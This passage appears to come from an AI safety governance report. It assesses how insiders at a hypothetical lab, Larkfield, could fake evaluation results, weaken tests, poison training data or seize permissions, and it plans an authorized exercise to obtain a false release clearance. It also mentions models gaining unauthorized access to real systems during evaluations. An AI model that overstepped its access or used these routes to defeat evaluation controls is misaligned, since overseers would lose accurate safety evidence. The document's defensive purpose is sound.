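Suppose Larkfield has divided its safety duties, requires three of five approvals for a release, repeats every test that informs a major decision, and sends the raw results to its board's safety committee. For each route, the table shows the smallest group that could reliably cause a false clearance or hide the evidence against one.

| Route | Before | After |
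|---|---|---|
| Falsify a test score | 1: any evaluation engineer | 3: two logging-team members and the engineer who repeats the test |
| Make the test too weak | 1: any evaluation engineer | 2: the designer and the engineer who repeats the test |
| Release a model despite a bad result | 1: head of safety | 3: three release approvers |
| Alter the evaluation code | 1: automated reviewer or its administrator | 2: the author and the engineer who approves the change, or 3 if the repeat uses a separate script |
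| Grant oneself extra permissions | 1: head of infrastructure | 2: head of infrastructure and the outside approver |
| Close a report about missing results | 1: automated reviewer or its administrator | 1: automated reviewer, though the person who filed the report gets a notice |
| Poison the private training data | 1: any researcher who can edit it | 1: any researcher who can edit it |

Before the changes, eight people and one automated system could act alone on the first five routes. Now none of them can do so reliably. A dishonest test designer might still succeed, because a repeat test can miss a falsification.

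The designer and the repeat tester are probably the most worrying pair to collude. Three of Larkfield's five evaluation engineers work on each test, which leaves two who can repeat it. If Larkfield chooses between those two at random, a designer who has recruited one of them has a 50% chance that the recruit will repeat the test. For a bioweapons test, the pair would be the company's two virologists, and no one else at Larkfield knows enough to contradict them, so an outside virologist should repeat those tests.

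The head of infrastructure and the outside approver could be even more powerful together, since they could give themselves permissions that defeat several other controls. Larkfield should automatically notify the board committee whenever anyone gains access to the logs or signing keys.

Training data is the largest remaining gap. None of the eight acts in Larkfield's original authority table covered it, so the company never divided control of it. One researcher could poison the data and produce a model that passes every test, even if the tests are run honestly. Larkfield should screen the data, record its origins, and require a second person to approve changes to it. Larkfield is much harder to subvert than it was, but an assessor should still fail it until it divides control of the training data.

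The counts also leave out the possibility that the chief executive could pressure three approvers without any of them joining a plot. The raw results would still reach the board committee, so the chief executive would have trouble hiding what the approvers had ignored.

### An exercise in obtaining a false clearance

The table's predictions are untested until someone tries to defeat the controls. Larkfield could authorize testers to seek approval for a model that should fail, without putting anyone at risk.

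The board's safety committee approves the exercise in writing and appoints two referees, an internal auditor and an outside lawyer. The referees keep the plan in a sealed file, and either can stop the exercise at any time. The head of safety, the release approvers and most of the evaluation team don't know when it will happen.

The referees choose an old model whose hacking abilities are no greater than those of models anyone can download, and give it a new project name. They know it scores 31% on the cyber test, but a model must score below 20% to pass. If the approvers clear it, the release system sends it to a dummy server with no connection to customers or the internet.

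The referees should check that isolation themselves before starting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were running without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them access to the internet.

The exercise has three rounds:

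1. A volunteer evaluation engineer, working alone, designs a weak test and tries to get a score below 20%.
2. The same engineer tries again with the help of the colleague who repeats the test.
3. An executive follows a script and asks all five release approvers to sign before the repeat test is finished.

The testers may use only their normal access. They may not threaten or bribe anyone, use another person's account, read private messages or touch the records of real models. If an employee reports something suspicious, the round ends and Larkfield thanks the employee. Larkfield shouldn't punish people who were fooled.

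Larkfield fails a round if the model gets clearance. It also fails if someone blocks the model but the logs don't show what the testers did, because an investigator couldn't trace a real saboteur's actions either. According to the authority assessment, the pair in the second round will produce a convincing low score. The pair could still fail to get the model cleared if an approver asks why the score is so much lower than researchers' experience with the model would suggest.

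Afterwards, the referees cancel any approval and label the exercise's log entries without deleting them. The board committee receives the full results, and Larkfield can send the methods to regulators confidentially. A single successful attempt shows that a control needs fixing. Failed attempts are weaker evidence, because even if five separate attempts by the same route all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Larkfield should therefore repeat the exercise with different testers and methods, and again whenever it changes the controls.
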